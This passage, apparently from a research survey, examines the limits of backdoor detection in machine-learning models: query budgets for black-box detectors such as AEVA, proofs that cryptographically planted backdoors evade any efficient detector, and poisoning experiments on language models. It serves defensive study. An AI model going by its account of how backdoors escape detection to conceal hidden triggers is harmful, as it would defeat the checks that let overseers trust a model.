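The exact query budgets assume that the defender knows the target label, has a list of candidate triggers that includes a working one, and knows how each possible model would respond, but someone using AEVA has none of this information.

Not knowing the target label is the smaller problem, at least for random search, because the defender can count all ten labels at once for each candidate and look for one that dominates. In the example with 3,689 candidates, allowing for ten possible targets raises the total only from 2.3 million to about 3.1 million queries, if the margin holds for every label.

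Not having a list of candidate triggers is a much bigger problem. A 4×4 colour patch has 48 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^115 possible patterns before counting positions. Many similar patterns may activate the backdoor, but the defender doesn't know what share of all patterns do, so they can't calculate how many queries they need. Any list the defender draws up may also leave out triggers such as warps or style changes.

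However, a defender who only wants to know whether something is wrong may need far fewer queries than one who wants to find the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the fixed photograph shows a cat, but in both families two thirds of the candidate triggers make every model classify it as "aeroplane" or "car". A single query with one of these triggers shows that a tiny patch in the corner changes the label, which would be suspicious in any classifier, although finding the working trigger can take up to 15 queries.

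### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors exist that no efficient query-based test can detect. "Efficient" refers to the total computation, including the queries. Hwang and Seok's limit, by contrast, applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power. The cryptographic assumption is weak by the standards of the field. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, is enough.

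This rules out a query-based detector that is both efficient and guaranteed to work on any model from an untrusted trainer. A model that passes AEVA, or any successor to it, could still have a backdoor. But the proof concerns a trainer who deliberately makes the backdoor undetectable, and it doesn't show that patches, blended patterns or warps learned from poisoned data are equally well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that someone who can inspect the model could probably detect backdoors planted through data poisoning.

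*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, by Kaneko (2026), gives a reason to expect poisoning-based backdoors to differ from cryptographic ones. Suppose an attacker uses only labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it that way either.

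Kaneko tested this on language models that read sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies of the rule were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both did no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

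This doesn't solve the black-box defender's problem, because Kaneko's defender has the weights and already has labelled examples of triggers. A black-box defender has to find the first trigger before they can learn anything from it. The result also concerns reconstructing the attacker's rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

Detecting ordinary data poisoning also has a limit, which doesn't depend on cryptography. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector works against every possible poisoning attack. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a universal detector with an error rate of 10% would need a training set of at least 10^3697 examples, even if it could examine that set and knew exactly how clean images are distributed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. However, the theorem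 shows only that every detector fails against some attack, which may be one that nobody would use. Goldwasser and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, because the same kind of backdoor defeats every efficient query-based detector.

A detector therefore has to assume something about the trigger, as AEVA and SCALE-UP both do. Without such an assumption, it can't distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that the model learned from ordinary photographs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball in a photograph, which can work as a trigger on models trained on ImageNet even though nobody has tampered with the data.

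Input-level detectors face different limits, because they see the trigger during an attack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who must decide whether a given input activates a backdoor. The defender predicts the input's label several times, each time from a small random sample of other inputs and the model's labels for them. If most predictions disagree with the model's label for the input, the defender flags it.

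With unlimited computing power, this works almost every time if the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger and the backdoor changes the model's answers on few enough inputs. That limit gets stricter as the class of models gets more complex, so for a large neural network the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect very few inputs. With realistic computing power, the guarantee fails for sufficiently general models. Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in such models from any efficient defender, even one who has the complete model and the triggering input.
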